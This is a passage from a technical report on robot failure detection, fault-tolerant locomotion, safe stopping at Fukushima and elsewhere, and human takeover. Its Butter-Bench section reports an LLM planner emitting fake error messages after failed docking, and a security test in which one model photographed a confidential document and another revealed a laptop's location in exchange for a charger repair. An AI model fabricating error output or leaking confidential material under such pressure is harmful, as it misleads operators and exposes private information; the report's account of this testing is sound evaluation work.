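d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

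f is the current list of features, μ is its average in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary, individually and together. For a single feature with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6.5 is three standard deviations from the average, so d² is 9. If the standard deviation were 3, the same value would give a d² of only 0.25.

Many VLAs generate actions by refining random noise, so the features change even when the scene doesn't. VLA-FAIL calculates this score with the same noise sample every time, so a change in the score reflects a change in what the robot senses or has to do.

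The other score also compares overlapping plans, but uses one plan each time instead of a batch. It divides the disagreement by the distance the arm is about to move, so a 1-centimetre mismatch counts ten times as much during a 2-centimetre adjustment as during a 20-centimetre swing. A policy that is working properly sometimes changes its plan, so the software averages this score over time, which delays the alarm.

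Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two VLAs on six real tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening drawers, with about 80 runs per task. VLA-FAIL increased computing time by 1.3% for one VLA and 2.2% for the other. With a 5% limit on each score, it caught from 52% of X-VLA's failures on the block task to 100% on a kitchen task. It caught 89% of π0.5's failures on the kitchen task but only 33% on a task where the robot had to follow instructions about a mixer.

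The thresholds came from only 20 successful runs, and with that number the conformal formula sets each threshold at the highest score. Seligmann and colleagues warn that one unusual run can then raise a threshold and hide real failures. A small sample can also leave a threshold too low, which causes false alarms. On the drawer task with π0.5, VLA-FAIL raised false alarms in a third of the successful runs, although its two 5% limits should together allow no more than 10% on average.

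The two scores detect different failures. The one based on changed features detected a policy that kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt, while the one based on disagreeing plans detected jerky movements. Both can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They could also miss the robot that mistakes a puddle's reflection for open floor, if the image produces ordinary features and a smooth plan. Seligmann and colleagues advise against relying on the detector alone for safety, especially around people.

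FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), also needs no failed runs. It combines a check for unfamiliar observations with a measure of how widely sampled action chunks spread. Seligmann and colleagues tested the spread measure with 32 samples per step. It beat VLA-FAIL on some tasks, including the mixer task, but it was too slow to run live on their VLAs, so they applied it to recordings.

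### Using only the robot's commands

SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and VLA-FAIL all need access to the policy's internal features, which the maker of a closed model may not provide. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the commands that the policy sends to the robot. Its detector calculates the average squared difference between overlapping plans and the overall size of the commands in the latest chunk. It includes command size because oversized corrections often precede a failure.

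A small neural network with memory combines these numbers with the elapsed time and a numerical summary of the task description. It takes about 3 milliseconds per chunk. Like SAFE, it learns from runs labelled as successes or failures. It uses up to 50 runs per task.

Huang, Li and colleagues focused on detecting failures early. After the first quarter of a run, ActProbe's ROC-AUC on new simulated tasks averaged 74%, compared with 65% for the simpler version of SAFE. They argue that internal features combine information about a scene's appearance with information about the policy's behaviour, so a detector that relies on them learns what its training scenes look like. That would explain why SAFE's performance drops more on new tasks.

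The results were much worse on a real humanoid. The researchers trained the detector and set its threshold entirely in simulation, then applied it to recordings of the humanoid picking up two unfamiliar objects. ActProbe was right in 6 of 12 runs with a pear and 5 of 12 with a milk carton, while SAFE was right in 2 and 3. Random guessing would be right in about 6 of 12. A team would need recordings from its own robot before it could use such a detector in a cell.

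### Checking plans and results by eye

Guardian (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) is a vision-language model that checks a robot's work at two points. Before the robot moves, it compares the proposed plan with the instruction and a picture of the scene. After each subtask, it compares images from before and after to assess whether the subtask succeeded. The plan check can catch some mistakes, such as missing or misordered steps, before they do any harm.

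The researchers created failures from successful runs to get enough training data. In simulation, they left the gripper open or sent it to the wrong object. For real recordings, they kept the images and changed the instruction, so a recording of a robot putting a cup on a plate might become a failed attempt to put it beside the plate. They also replaced some final images with the initial ones, so that nothing appeared to have happened. The full dataset has more than 36,000 examples, and the model's accuracy rose steadily as they added more.

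Guardian judged 77% to 86% of the subtasks correctly on three sets of real images it had not trained on, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-4o. A version of Guardian that answers directly takes 0.7 seconds per check, while the most accurate version writes out its reasoning first and takes 4.3 seconds.

Pacaud and colleagues then connected Guardian to a real robot arm, which could replan and try again up to three times after an alarm. With Guardian, the arm succeeded in 44 of 60 ordinary runs, up from 34 without it, and in 38 of 60 runs in which a person moved or swapped objects, up from 9. But a poor checker can make the arm fail more often than with no checker. When the same vision-language model did the checking without the special training, the arm succeeded in only 28 of the ordinary runs.

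The table compares what each detector needs. The time per check does not include the wait for a sign of failure to appear, which is often much longer. In the chair test, for example, Sentinel's alarms came an average of 9.6 seconds into the run.

| Detector | Access needed | Training or calibration data | Time per check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, plan comparison | Batches of sampled actions | Successful runs | Time to sample a batch | Slows down large policies |
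| Sentinel, progress check | Video and task description | None | 14 seconds | Queries to a large model |
| SAFE | Internal features | Successful and failed runs | Under 1 millisecond | Recording failures |
| Hide-and-Seek | Internal features | Successful and failed runs | 1 millisecond | Recording failures |
| VLA-FAIL | Internal features and actions | The policy's training data and successful runs | 1 to 3 milliseconds | About an hour of preparation |
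| ActProbe | Actions and task description | Successful and failed runs | 3 milliseconds | Recording failures |
| Guardian | Images, plan and instruction | 36,000 manufactured examples | 0.7 to 4.3 seconds | Running a large model |

### Gaining time for a slow model

Fast detectors output a number without an explanation, while models that can interpret a scene take seconds to run. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) combines the two and adds a planner that keeps alternative actions available to the robot while the slow model runs.

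The fast part uses a language model to convert a description of the scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software compares each new embedding with those stored from normal operation and reports an anomaly if the new one is too far from all of them. This takes a fraction of a second because the model doesn't have to write anything. In the researchers' tests, this method detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned in words, even when a fairly small model produced the embeddings.

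An anomaly triggers the slow part, where a larger language model assesses whether it matters. The robot continues its task if it doesn't; otherwise, the model picks one of several fallbacks the designers prepared. For the tracked robot, these might be waiting in an alcove or reversing to the entrance.

Until the slow model answers, the planner allows only movements that keep every fallback within reach for the longest time the answer may take. Suppose the answer can take five seconds and the tracked robot is driving at 10 centimetres per second, so that it will cover half a metre. If the floor ahead drops 30 centimetres at a step that the robot can't climb back up, driving on would rule out the retreat to the entrance, so the planner must stop the robot before the step or steer it elsewhere. If the floor is level for the next metre and both fallbacks stay reachable, the robot can keep working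 while it waits.

This extends the recoverable set from one backup to several, because nobody knows yet which one the robot will need. It also makes a slow model far more useful. Sentinel's vision-language model can take 14 seconds to report that a run is failing, and nothing in Sentinel keeps a backup available in the meantime.

A robot that must keep many fallbacks available may hardly be able to move while it waits for the slow model to respond. The planner also needs a dependable upper limit on the response time, which is hard to give when the model runs in the cloud and the robot is behind a metre of concrete. An anomaly that the fast detector misses never reaches the slow model.

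## The case for adapting without a diagnosis

A failure detector can stop the tracked robot before it carries an empty gripper to the waste bin, but the bolt is still on the floor. Diagnosing a fault leads to a remedy only if engineers prepared one for it. Researchers in damage recovery prefer to have the robot quickly find a way of moving that still works, without first working out what broke.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues argue for adapting to damage without diagnosing it, because self-diagnosis needs expensive sensors and engineers can't foresee every kind of damage. An injured animal instead tries different ways of walking until it finds a limp that hurts less.

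### Thousands of gaits, computed in advance

Their main robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera for measuring its own walking speed. A list of 36 numbers defined each gait by setting how far and when the joints swung. There are far too many such lists to try them all on a damaged robot, so the researchers first built a map of usefully different gaits.

The map sorts gaits by the share of time each foot spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Six legs with five options each give 15,625 cells, and each cell can hold one gait. A program fills the cells by simulating the undamaged robot:

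1. It generates 400 random gaits, simulates each one for five seconds and stores it in the matching cell with the distance it covered.
2. It copies a gait from a randomly chosen cell, changes a few of the 36 numbers and simulates the result.
3. It stores the new gait if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has simulated 40 million gaits.

Building the map took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, but engineers have to do it only once for each robot design. The map held about 13,000 gaits. Many are poor choices for an undamaged robot, but a gait that hardly uses the left middle leg becomes useful if the robot loses that leg.

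### A few trials on the damaged robot

The search starts when the robot's performance drops by an amount that the user has chosen. The robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed for five seconds and measures how fast it really went. The result also changes the predictions for similar gaits. After the first trial, ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for any gait x is:

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, χ) × (measured speed of χ − P(χ))

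Here χ is the gait the robot has just tried, and P is the speed the simulation predicted. The similarity k is 1 for identical gaits and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose the simulation predicted 0.32 metres per second for the first gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.04, an error of −0.28. This one trial can rule out a whole family of gaits, because the error also lowers the predictions for similar ones. The prediction for a gait with k at 0.75 drops from 0.31 to 0.10. A gait that barely uses the damaged leg, with k near 0, keeps its prediction of 0.25 and becomes the better choice.

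The software adds a small bonus for uncertainty to each gait's predicted speed and tries the gait with the highest total next, so that it doesn't ignore unexplored parts of the map. It stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest remaining prediction. For example, the search ends if the next gait reaches 0.24 metres per second and no remaining prediction exceeds 0.26.

Cully and colleagues ran 40 searches in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed of the gaits they found with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

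| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damaged conditions, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The slowest 5% of searches took more than 134 seconds. In simulation, a standard search through the 36 numbers found no working gait without the map.

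The researchers also gave an eight-jointed arm 14 different faults, such as jammed joints and joints stuck 45 degrees out of alignment, and had it drop a ball into a bin. With 12 of the faults, the arm got within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in every run. With the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs because the map did not contain the movements that would have worked.

These results are strong evidence that a robot with plenty of legs or joints can recover without finding the broken part. But it still has to detect the drop in performance, and it needs a working sensor to score each trial. If radiation speckle corrupted the camera's speed estimate, the robot could reject a good gait.

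### Training one policy on many faults

More recent work moves the trial and error into simulation. Thousands of simulated robots practise walking, and the software cuts the torque of a random joint at a random moment. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy for following the commanded speed without falling. *Saving the Limping* (2022) describes an early version for jammed joints that kept a real four-legged robot walking forwards with one joint locked.

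On a real robot, the policy receives no report of which joint has failed, so it has to infer the robot's condition from recent motion, such as a knee that doesn't bend when commanded. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, make this easier by training two networks together. A critic, used only during training, receives the true fault and estimates how well the robot is doing. The policy receives only three sets of readings, taken a fiftieth of a second apart, and learns to reproduce the critic's internal summary from them.

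Gravina and colleagues trained the policy for Kyon, a 68-kilogram robot with four legs and 12 joints. Each simulated fault weakened a single joint, leaving it 25% of its normal torque early in training and gradually less, down to zero, as the policy improved. The policy also chose how fast to step, because a heavy robot can't recover with quick, small hops. The real Kyon kept walking on flat ground after a rear knee suddenly lost all power, but they give no success rate for the real robot.

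Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots instead of on a list of faults. The policy can use up to 18 seconds of past motion. When the researchers locked a knee on a real four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs after two to three seconds. Another robot, with its lower legs cut off, stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to move by making large swings of its thighs. Training included neither kind of damage. These are also demonstrations, without success rates.

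*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best figures from real hardware. Its four-legged robot carries an arm and leans its body to extend the arm's reach, which makes falls more likely. A small network estimates the probability that each of the 12 leg joints is faulty, and the software avoids leaning on a bad leg. The robot had to pick up an object from the ground and put it on a table 50, 75 or 90 centimetres high. The results table combines the three heights.

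| Fault in one leg joint | Runs without a fall | Object placed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| No torque | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Locked (not in training) | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

These are good results for a robot that would otherwise often fall, but they cover only one failed joint at a time. A robot that falls one time in six when a joint locks would also be hard to accept in a contaminated cell.

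Designers can also keep the original controller and train a second network to correct its commands. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) takes this approach with a robot hand. The second network compares recent commands with the hand's responses and receives no explicit information about the fault.

### Recovering the task

Even an undamaged robot needs to recover when a task goes wrong. A VLA policy trained only on successful grasps has no examples of what to do with an empty gripper. Developers can add recordings of failures and corrections, in which an operator lets the policy run, takes over when the gripper misses a bolt, and steers it back for another attempt. The policy can then learn to try again without working out why it missed.

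The robot can also go back to an earlier step. Software divides the job into finding, grasping, carrying and releasing the bolt, and checks a condition after each step, such as whether the fingers closed on something. If the check fails, the robot repeats the step. Repeating the step won't help if the bolt has fallen down a drain, so a language model might replan instead, for example by having the robot photograph the drain, report the loss and move on to the next item.

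Repeated attempts help less than they would if each attempt were independent. Guardian's checks raised a real arm's success rate in ordinary runs from 57% to 73%, with up to three replans allowed. Even three independent attempts, each with a 57% chance, would succeed 92% of the time. Many of the failures probably had causes that another attempt didn't remove, or the checker missed them.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as planners for a small wheeled robot at the company Andon Labs. The models chose from simple actions such as driving, taking a photo, sending a message and docking. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the delivery tasks, while people using the same controls completed 95%. Each model had only five attempts at each task, and all the models are now more than a year old.

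The episode most relevant to recovery happened during development, outside the scored tests. The robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had malfunctioned. After two failed attempts to dock, Claude Sonnet 3.5 sensibly recommended that a person check the dock and clear any obstacles, but the next message repeated the instruction to dock. After about 20 rounds, the model was producing fake error messages, a mock therapy session and a musical about docking. Newer models didn't repeat this, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

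The control loop was at least as much to blame as the model, whose strange output attracted the attention. By the second attempt the model was correctly requesting help, but the loop did not pass the request to a person or limit the number of attempts. A robot in a sealed cell would need both safeguards, because it cannot fix a broken charging dock by replanning.

Sharrock and colleagues later ran a security test in which they offered to fix a supposedly broken charger if the model sent them a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, perhaps without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed the laptop's location.

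### The weakening motor

Trial and error has fewer movements to test on the tracked robot, because two tracks allow far less variety than six legs. But if the robot can no longer turn sharply left because its right motor is weak, it could still brake its right track and pivot three quarters of the way round to the right, provided no pipes were within the wider sweep. It would end up facing the same way as after the left turn.

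A policy trained on weak motors could adjust more smoothly, driving the left track less hard when the right one lags. How well this works depends on the range of faults in training. The faults in the Kyon training left a joint with at most 25% of its torque, so a motor that still has 80% falls outside that range. Random variation of up to 20% in the simulated motors' stiffness may have covered part of the gap.

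A policy that compensates well for a weakening motor can also hide the decline, as steering corrections do. If the motor keeps losing torque, the inspection could go smoothly until the robot is too weak to climb the ramp out of the cell.

### Does the robot need to know what broke?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) points out that the gait map assumes a robot can recover without knowing the cause of the damage. The six-legged robot shows that this is sometimes true, but three studies from 2026 suggest that it would recover better with a diagnosis.

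In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) describe each joint's health as a number between 0 and 1. In training, a joint with a health of 0.7 carries out only 70% of each command. A network estimates these numbers from the last ten steps of commands and motion, and passes them to the policy. The table compares this policy with one trained on the same damage but without the estimates, and with one trained without damage. All the tests were in simulation, with some joints degraded.

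| Task | Never trained on damage | Trained on damage | Trained on damage, with health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot walking on flat ground (average score) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Four-legged robot walking on flat ground (average score) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Arm stacking cubes (success rate) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm opening a cabinet drawer (success rate) | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

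Training with damage helped surprisingly little on its own. The comparison is not entirely fair, because removing the health network also removed the ten-step history it used as input, so some of the gain may come from memory rather than from an explicit estimate. In about 18% of the damage conditions for the arm, the policy that used the estimates did no better than the one trained without damage.

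The experiments by Zhong and colleagues are a better test, because their leg policy reads 30 past observations with or without the fault estimator. In simulation with one dead joint, the robot avoided falling in an average of 53% of runs without the estimator and 81% with it. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, go further by using a learned diagnosis to choose between policies, each specialised for a different leg failure. On a healthy robot, this did about as well as a single policy of similar size, and its advantage grew as the faults became more severe.

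All three systems estimate where capability has been lost, but none identifies the cause. A health value of 0.8 could result from a worn gear or a radiation-damaged motor driver. The estimate is probably enough for choosing the next step, even though it provides much less information than residual-based isolation is meant to.

The cause of a fault matters when it changes the remedy. An overheated motor may recover if the robot stops and lets it cool, while a motor that is losing torque to radiation will get worse the longer the robot stays. A robot with a hydraulic leak should leave before it runs out of fluid, even if it still drives well. An adaptive controller that measures only lost torque would treat all of these faults alike.

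The operator also needs to know what the robot can still do. A robot that can limp across a flat floor may be unable to climb a ramp or brake on a slope. Hybrids handle this well, because the software can send its health estimates to the operator as well as to the policy. If the estimate fell steadily, the operator could see that the robot must leave while it can still climb the ramp. The guard in a runtime-assurance system could use the same estimate to allow for weaker motors. But an estimate that is too optimistic could be worse than none, and Zhang, Wang and Zuo have not yet tested theirs on real hardware.

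Trial movements are a more immediate danger. The six-legged robot could travel a metre and a half in one five-second trial, and some kinds of damage could make it flip over. The tracked robot would cover 50 centimetres in five seconds at half speed, which is too far when a pipe is 30 centimetres away. Even gathering information can go wrong, as in the *Butter-Bench* trials, where a robot drove towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge.

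Policies trained on faults avoid much of this danger because they adjust while the robot is moving, often within a fraction of a second. The tracked robot could also limit its trials to one second at 5 centimetres per second, run them on open floor before it approaches the pipes, and keep its whiskers and safety relay active throughout. These precautions help less if a robot has to fall to learn. Liu and colleagues made a robot balance on two legs without ankle motors, and it walked steadily only on its third attempt. A humanoid that falls beside a hazard may not be able to try again, even if it can control how it falls.

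It is hard to rule out damage that a robot's training didn't cover. The walking robot with three legs and the 39 successful placements with a locked joint show that a policy can cope with some faults that weren't in its training. However, *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) reports that corrections learned while a simulated robot was running helped with mild and moderate faults but made performance worse at some of the most severe levels. Designers should therefore limit how long a robot may keep adapting, and have it go to a safe state and call for help if its movement doesn't improve.

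## Is stopping safe, and can a person take over in time?

In all five approaches, the robot's last resort is to stop and call for help. It does so if a fault matches no signature, a safety filter finds no permitted command, or a damaged robot can't find a usable gait. Stopping works only if the robot does no harm while it waits and the person who responds can still help.

### The robots left behind at Fukushima

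The clearest record of what happens to robots that stop where nobody can reach them comes from the reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Robots were lost there even though people drove all of them by remote control from the start, so the losses weren't failures of AI.

Quince, a tracked rescue robot, reached the top floor of the Unit 2 building in October 2011. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its communications cable snagged and left it stranded on the third floor. In July 2012, a robot called Survey Runner lost its cable link after three hours in the Unit 3 building. *Unit 3 Reactor Building Basement Torus Room Investigation* (2012), by the plant's owner, TEPCO, records that the robot had finished almost all its photographs and radiation readings, but that the crew couldn't get its sound equipment back. Most of the readings were between 100 and 240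 millisieverts per hour. Half an hour of recovery work there would have given a person at least nine times the highest dose any crew member received that day.

Nuclear engineers like cables because a crew can use them to retrieve a robot, but a snagged cable can also stop it from returning. *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi* (Asama, 2024) lists communication failures, operating mistakes and radiation damage as the direct causes of robots failing to return, and recommends combining cable with radio. A Fukushima operator's blog, described in IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*, recommends sending robots in pairs, so that one can relay the other's signal or help it if it gets stuck.

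In April 2015, TEPCO sent a 60-centimetre crawler through a pipe into the containment vessel around the Unit 1 reactor. Fallen objects forced the operators off the planned route and into a narrow passage, where the left track slipped into a cutout in the floor grating. TEPCO's *Development of a technology to investigate inside the Reactor Primary Containment Vessel* (2015), which reconstructs the accident from tests on a mock-up, reports that the right track caught in another gap as the operators tried to free the robot. They had trained for gaps in the floor, but Kondo's *Challenges for Fuel debris retrieval with Robotics technologies at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2016) explains that the real gap was bigger than the simulated one and that no detailed drawings of the grating existed. Three days later, the crew cut the cable and left the robot there.

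For the next robot, TEPCO adopted the rule "When in doubt, stop". The first run had shown that such a machine could tolerate a few more days of radiation, so the operators expected to have time to think. The new robot surveyed the other side of the vessel and inspected the stuck robot without getting caught. But radiation apparently damaged the camera that the crew needed to bring it back, as a later TEPCO report with the same title (2015) describes. Without a clear picture, they couldn't check the robot's shape before pulling it into the pipe, where it might have jammed, so they parked it by a wall.

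While operators stopped to think, the robot's radiation dose kept rising. In a test Asama describes, four cameras of the same model failed at doses between 141 and 224 gray. On the Unit 1 platform, where the dose rate was about 7 sieverts per hour (roughly 7 gray per hour for gamma rays), such a camera would last 20 to 32 hours. A twelve-hour pause to discuss a problem could use up half its life.

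TEPCO expected neither robot to obstruct the next survey. But six years later, the stuck robot lay on the route planned for a longer trip through the vessel, according to IRID (2021), the research institute developing the equipment. The plan included a preliminary survey to look for obstacles beyond the robot.

Another crawler got stuck in Unit 2 in February 2017, about three metres from the structure beneath the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot surveys Fukushima Daiichi containment vessel*. Its left track had stopped working. TEPCO's *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Investigation at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2017) records that the crew cut the cable and left the robot at the side of a rail, where it wouldn't obstruct later work. In February 2024, a cable that wouldn't feed out properly kept a snake-like robot from reaching its position in Unit 1 and disrupted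 the plan for a drone survey, according to TEPCO (2024).

These accounts don't count successful trips, so they can't show how often robots are lost. But they are good evidence that a robot that is harmless when it stops can be in the way years later, and that its chances of returning can fall while it waits.

### An arm that its crew can pull back

On 2 October 2026, after four postponements, TEPCO began work inside Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 2 with a 4.6-tonne remotely controlled arm up to 22 metres long, as Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) reported. Its first job is to cut away rails and cables with water jets. It should then collect a few grams of melted fuel, whereas the two earlier attempts collected about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press's *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

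TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) describes a plan to avoid stopping the robot arm inside the reactor where possible. Operators watch the current in the joint motors so that they can withdraw the arm for checks before anything breaks. When the arm has to stay inside, they keep it straight, because the opening leaves a gap of only 1 to 2 centimetres. If every camera on the arm fails, they can still bring it back with a stored movement program and a virtual model, which they have tested. If the tip fails, they can cut it off and recover the rest, although that would end the investigation. As a last resort, they can cut away the arm itself.

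A fault in July 2026 showed why these plans matter. During a check outside the reactor, the brake on one joint wouldn't open. Each joint has a brake that a permanent magnet holds closed when the power is off. To release it, an electromagnet cancels the magnet's pull and a spring draws the brake open. The engineers found nothing wrong with the commands, wiring or voltage. They tried a higher voltage and then vibration, but neither released the brake, and they concluded that the joint's motor unit needed replacing.

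This was a safe failure by the usual definition, because the arm held its position. If the brake had jammed while the arm was bent inside the vessel, it could have trapped the arm there. An integrity level limits only how often a brake fails to hold, so designers of robots that have to come back through a narrow opening need a separate limit on how often the brake fails to release.

Partial failures are easier to manage if the operators can still see. Asama describes software that combines four fish-eye cameras into a single view of the robot from above. In a radiation test, the cameras failed one by one between 23 and 94 minutes into the test, and each time the software rebuilt the view from the working cameras. This gives an operator time to drive the robot out before the view is lost.

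### Safe modes in space and under ice

Spacecraft come closest to the ideal of being able to wait for help. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, University of York, 2026) describes satellites that must deal with faults while out of contact with the ground. In a safe mode, such a satellite stops its normal work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands.

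A satellite in safe mode still has to control its orientation, manage its batteries and run a radio, so the safe state depends on a few functions that keep working after a fault. The satellite can wait a long time because sunlight supplies its power and there is usually nothing nearby to hit. Stopping does not help during a manoeuvre that has to finish. A probe that shuts down its engine while braking into orbit may fly past the planet, so its software has to continue the burn through most faults.

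Robot submarines have a good fallback in open water, where they can drop a weight, float to the surface and radio their position. Under an ice shelf, the same response would pin them against the ice, out of radio contact. British researchers lost the submarine Autosub2 beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, and a Swedish team lost its submarine Ran beneath another in 2024. Neither team recovered its vehicle, so nobody could examine the hardware to find the cause.

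A submarine under ice therefore has to turn back while it can still reach open water. Suppose it is 20 kilometres from the edge of the ice and travels at 1.5 metres per second. It needs 3.7 hours of battery power to get out, plus a reserve. If a thruster fault halves its speed, it needs 7.4 hours, and the battery may not last that long. The limit on how far it travels under the ice should assume the slower speed.

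Hawkins and colleagues call the planned response to leaving the operating domain a minimum risk strategy. Their example is a submersible that has sunk too deep and should rise to a permitted depth. That is sensible in open water, but both the rise and the place where the submersible then waits need checking against the surroundings.

### Robots that fall over

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a robot, but it is safe only if the machine then stays where it is. A humanoid will probably fall. Michele Silva, of the functional safety firm Reynolds & Moore, said in a story carried by Mint that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Agility Robotics' new Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU. If it toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of 5 degrees, it would hit the floor in about 1.3 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres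 per second. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, so these figures are only a rough guide.

ISO 25785-1, an international standard under development, covers dynamically stable industrial mobile robots, which may fall when they lose power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots, as well as other mobile robots that have to keep balancing. The scope is based on how a machine behaves because the industry couldn't easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. Its developers are also trying to avoid overlap with existing standards for driverless trucks and service robots. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the project won formal approval in May 2025, with publication due around May 2028. In July 2026, Mint reported that publication was still expected in mid-2028.

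Manufacturers are already acting ahead of the standard. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reported that Digit 5 can stop or sit down when its AI and sensors detect that a person is too close. According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers the response. Sitting brings the robot's weight closer to the ground and makes a fall much less likely. But because it is a controlled movement that needs power and working legs, it is a poor response to a dead battery, though a good one when a person approaches.

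Neura Robotics, a German company, takes a different approach with its 80-kilogram 4NE1. If a knee stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself, which the company's founder compares to a building imploding. This should protect people standing a step away. Beside a contaminated pipe, collapsing in place is also better than toppling over, but if the robot can't get up, someone has to go in and remove it.

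Dexmate, a company in California, puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics mounted low so that the robot stays upright without power. This is probably the best choice for the flat floor of a nuclear store. Wheels are less useful on ladders or rubble, and another Californian company, Noble Machines, is developing a two-legged robot for mines and construction sites.

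There is little public evidence on how well these responses work. Agility says its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but Claims Journal notes that earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about falls near people. Early access to Digit 5 does not begin until the first half of 2027.

Researchers have also tried to make falls less damaging. In the early 2000s, a Japanese team drew on judo breakfalls to make a humanoid squat as it fell backwards, so that it landed on its padded hip. A falling robot that first shrinks to half its height hits the floor with half the energy. However, the robot must predict the fall early enough to move, and the joint it needs for squatting may be the one that has failed. Preventing the fall is better, but even a robot with a control policy trained on leg faults can fall when a joint locks, so robots should stay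 at least their own height away from anything fragile.

### Can a person take over in time?

A fall is over before most people could reach for the controls. Slower emergencies leave more time, but Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver taking over from an automated car can need around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering.

Merat and colleagues (2014) had drivers in a simulator resume control either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for a while. In both conditions, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily, although their steering was more stable early on when the handover was predictable. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers five or seven seconds to deal with a hazard. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally made worse decisions.

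The 35 seconds measures how long drivers' control remains worse than normal, although they can touch the wheel or brake far sooner. At 20 centimetres per second, the tracked robot would travel 7 metres in that time, more than enough to hit a pipe 30 centimetres away. If the robot stops first, the same delay does little harm. The operator should therefore take over a stationary robot wherever stopping is safe, and expect to drive badly for the first half minute.

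Operators of remote robots probably need longer to take over than drivers, who can see their surroundings directly. In a 16-hour search-and-rescue drill, Burke and colleagues (2004) found that operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it. Those operators were already in control, so someone who had been doing other work would start with even less information. Protective clothing makes taking over harder still. The Fukushima operator described in IEEE Spectrum had to handle the controls in five pairs of gloves.

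Hawkins and colleagues also warn that watching a machine that rarely needs help is dull, and that people often miss the moment when it does. Their skills fade for lack of practice, while the situations that require them tend to be the hardest ones. The lack of practice gets worse as robots improve. At the robot submarine Sentry's rate of one troubled dive per 28 hours of operation, somebody who supervised a robot for four hours a day would deal with a problem about once a week. With a robot ten times as reliable, that person would get to practise about once every ten weeks.

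An operator can also override a robot that is doing the right thing. If the tracked robot reverses away from a weak patch of floor that its cameras don't show clearly, an operator who sees no reason for the retreat might send it forward again. Human operators controlled the first crawler in Unit 1 throughout, and the attempt to free it caught its other track. TEPCO reduces this risk for the 22-metre arm by having operators run movement programs tested on full-size mock-ups, which leaves them less room to improvise.

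A handover can also leave neither the person nor the AI in control. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-navigating ship that, in a channel of varying width, might repeatedly hand control to its crew and take it back. The crew may not be ready, or may be unsure who is steering. The tracked robot's manual reset makes the takeover explicit, and handing control back to the policy should require an equally deliberate step.

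All of this assumes that the operator's link works. Quince and Survey Runner both became unrecoverable after cable trouble. A robot that has lost its link can't hand over control to anyone, so designers have to choose in advance whether it will wait for the link to return or drive back towards the last place where the link worked.

There is solid evidence on how quickly people can take over from automation in cars, but little for robots in hazardous settings. Most of the warnings about attention, skills and overrides come from expert guidance rather than measurements of robot operators. They are still plausible enough that a safety case should not rely on handover until the team has tested it with its own operators.

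### Comparing the options

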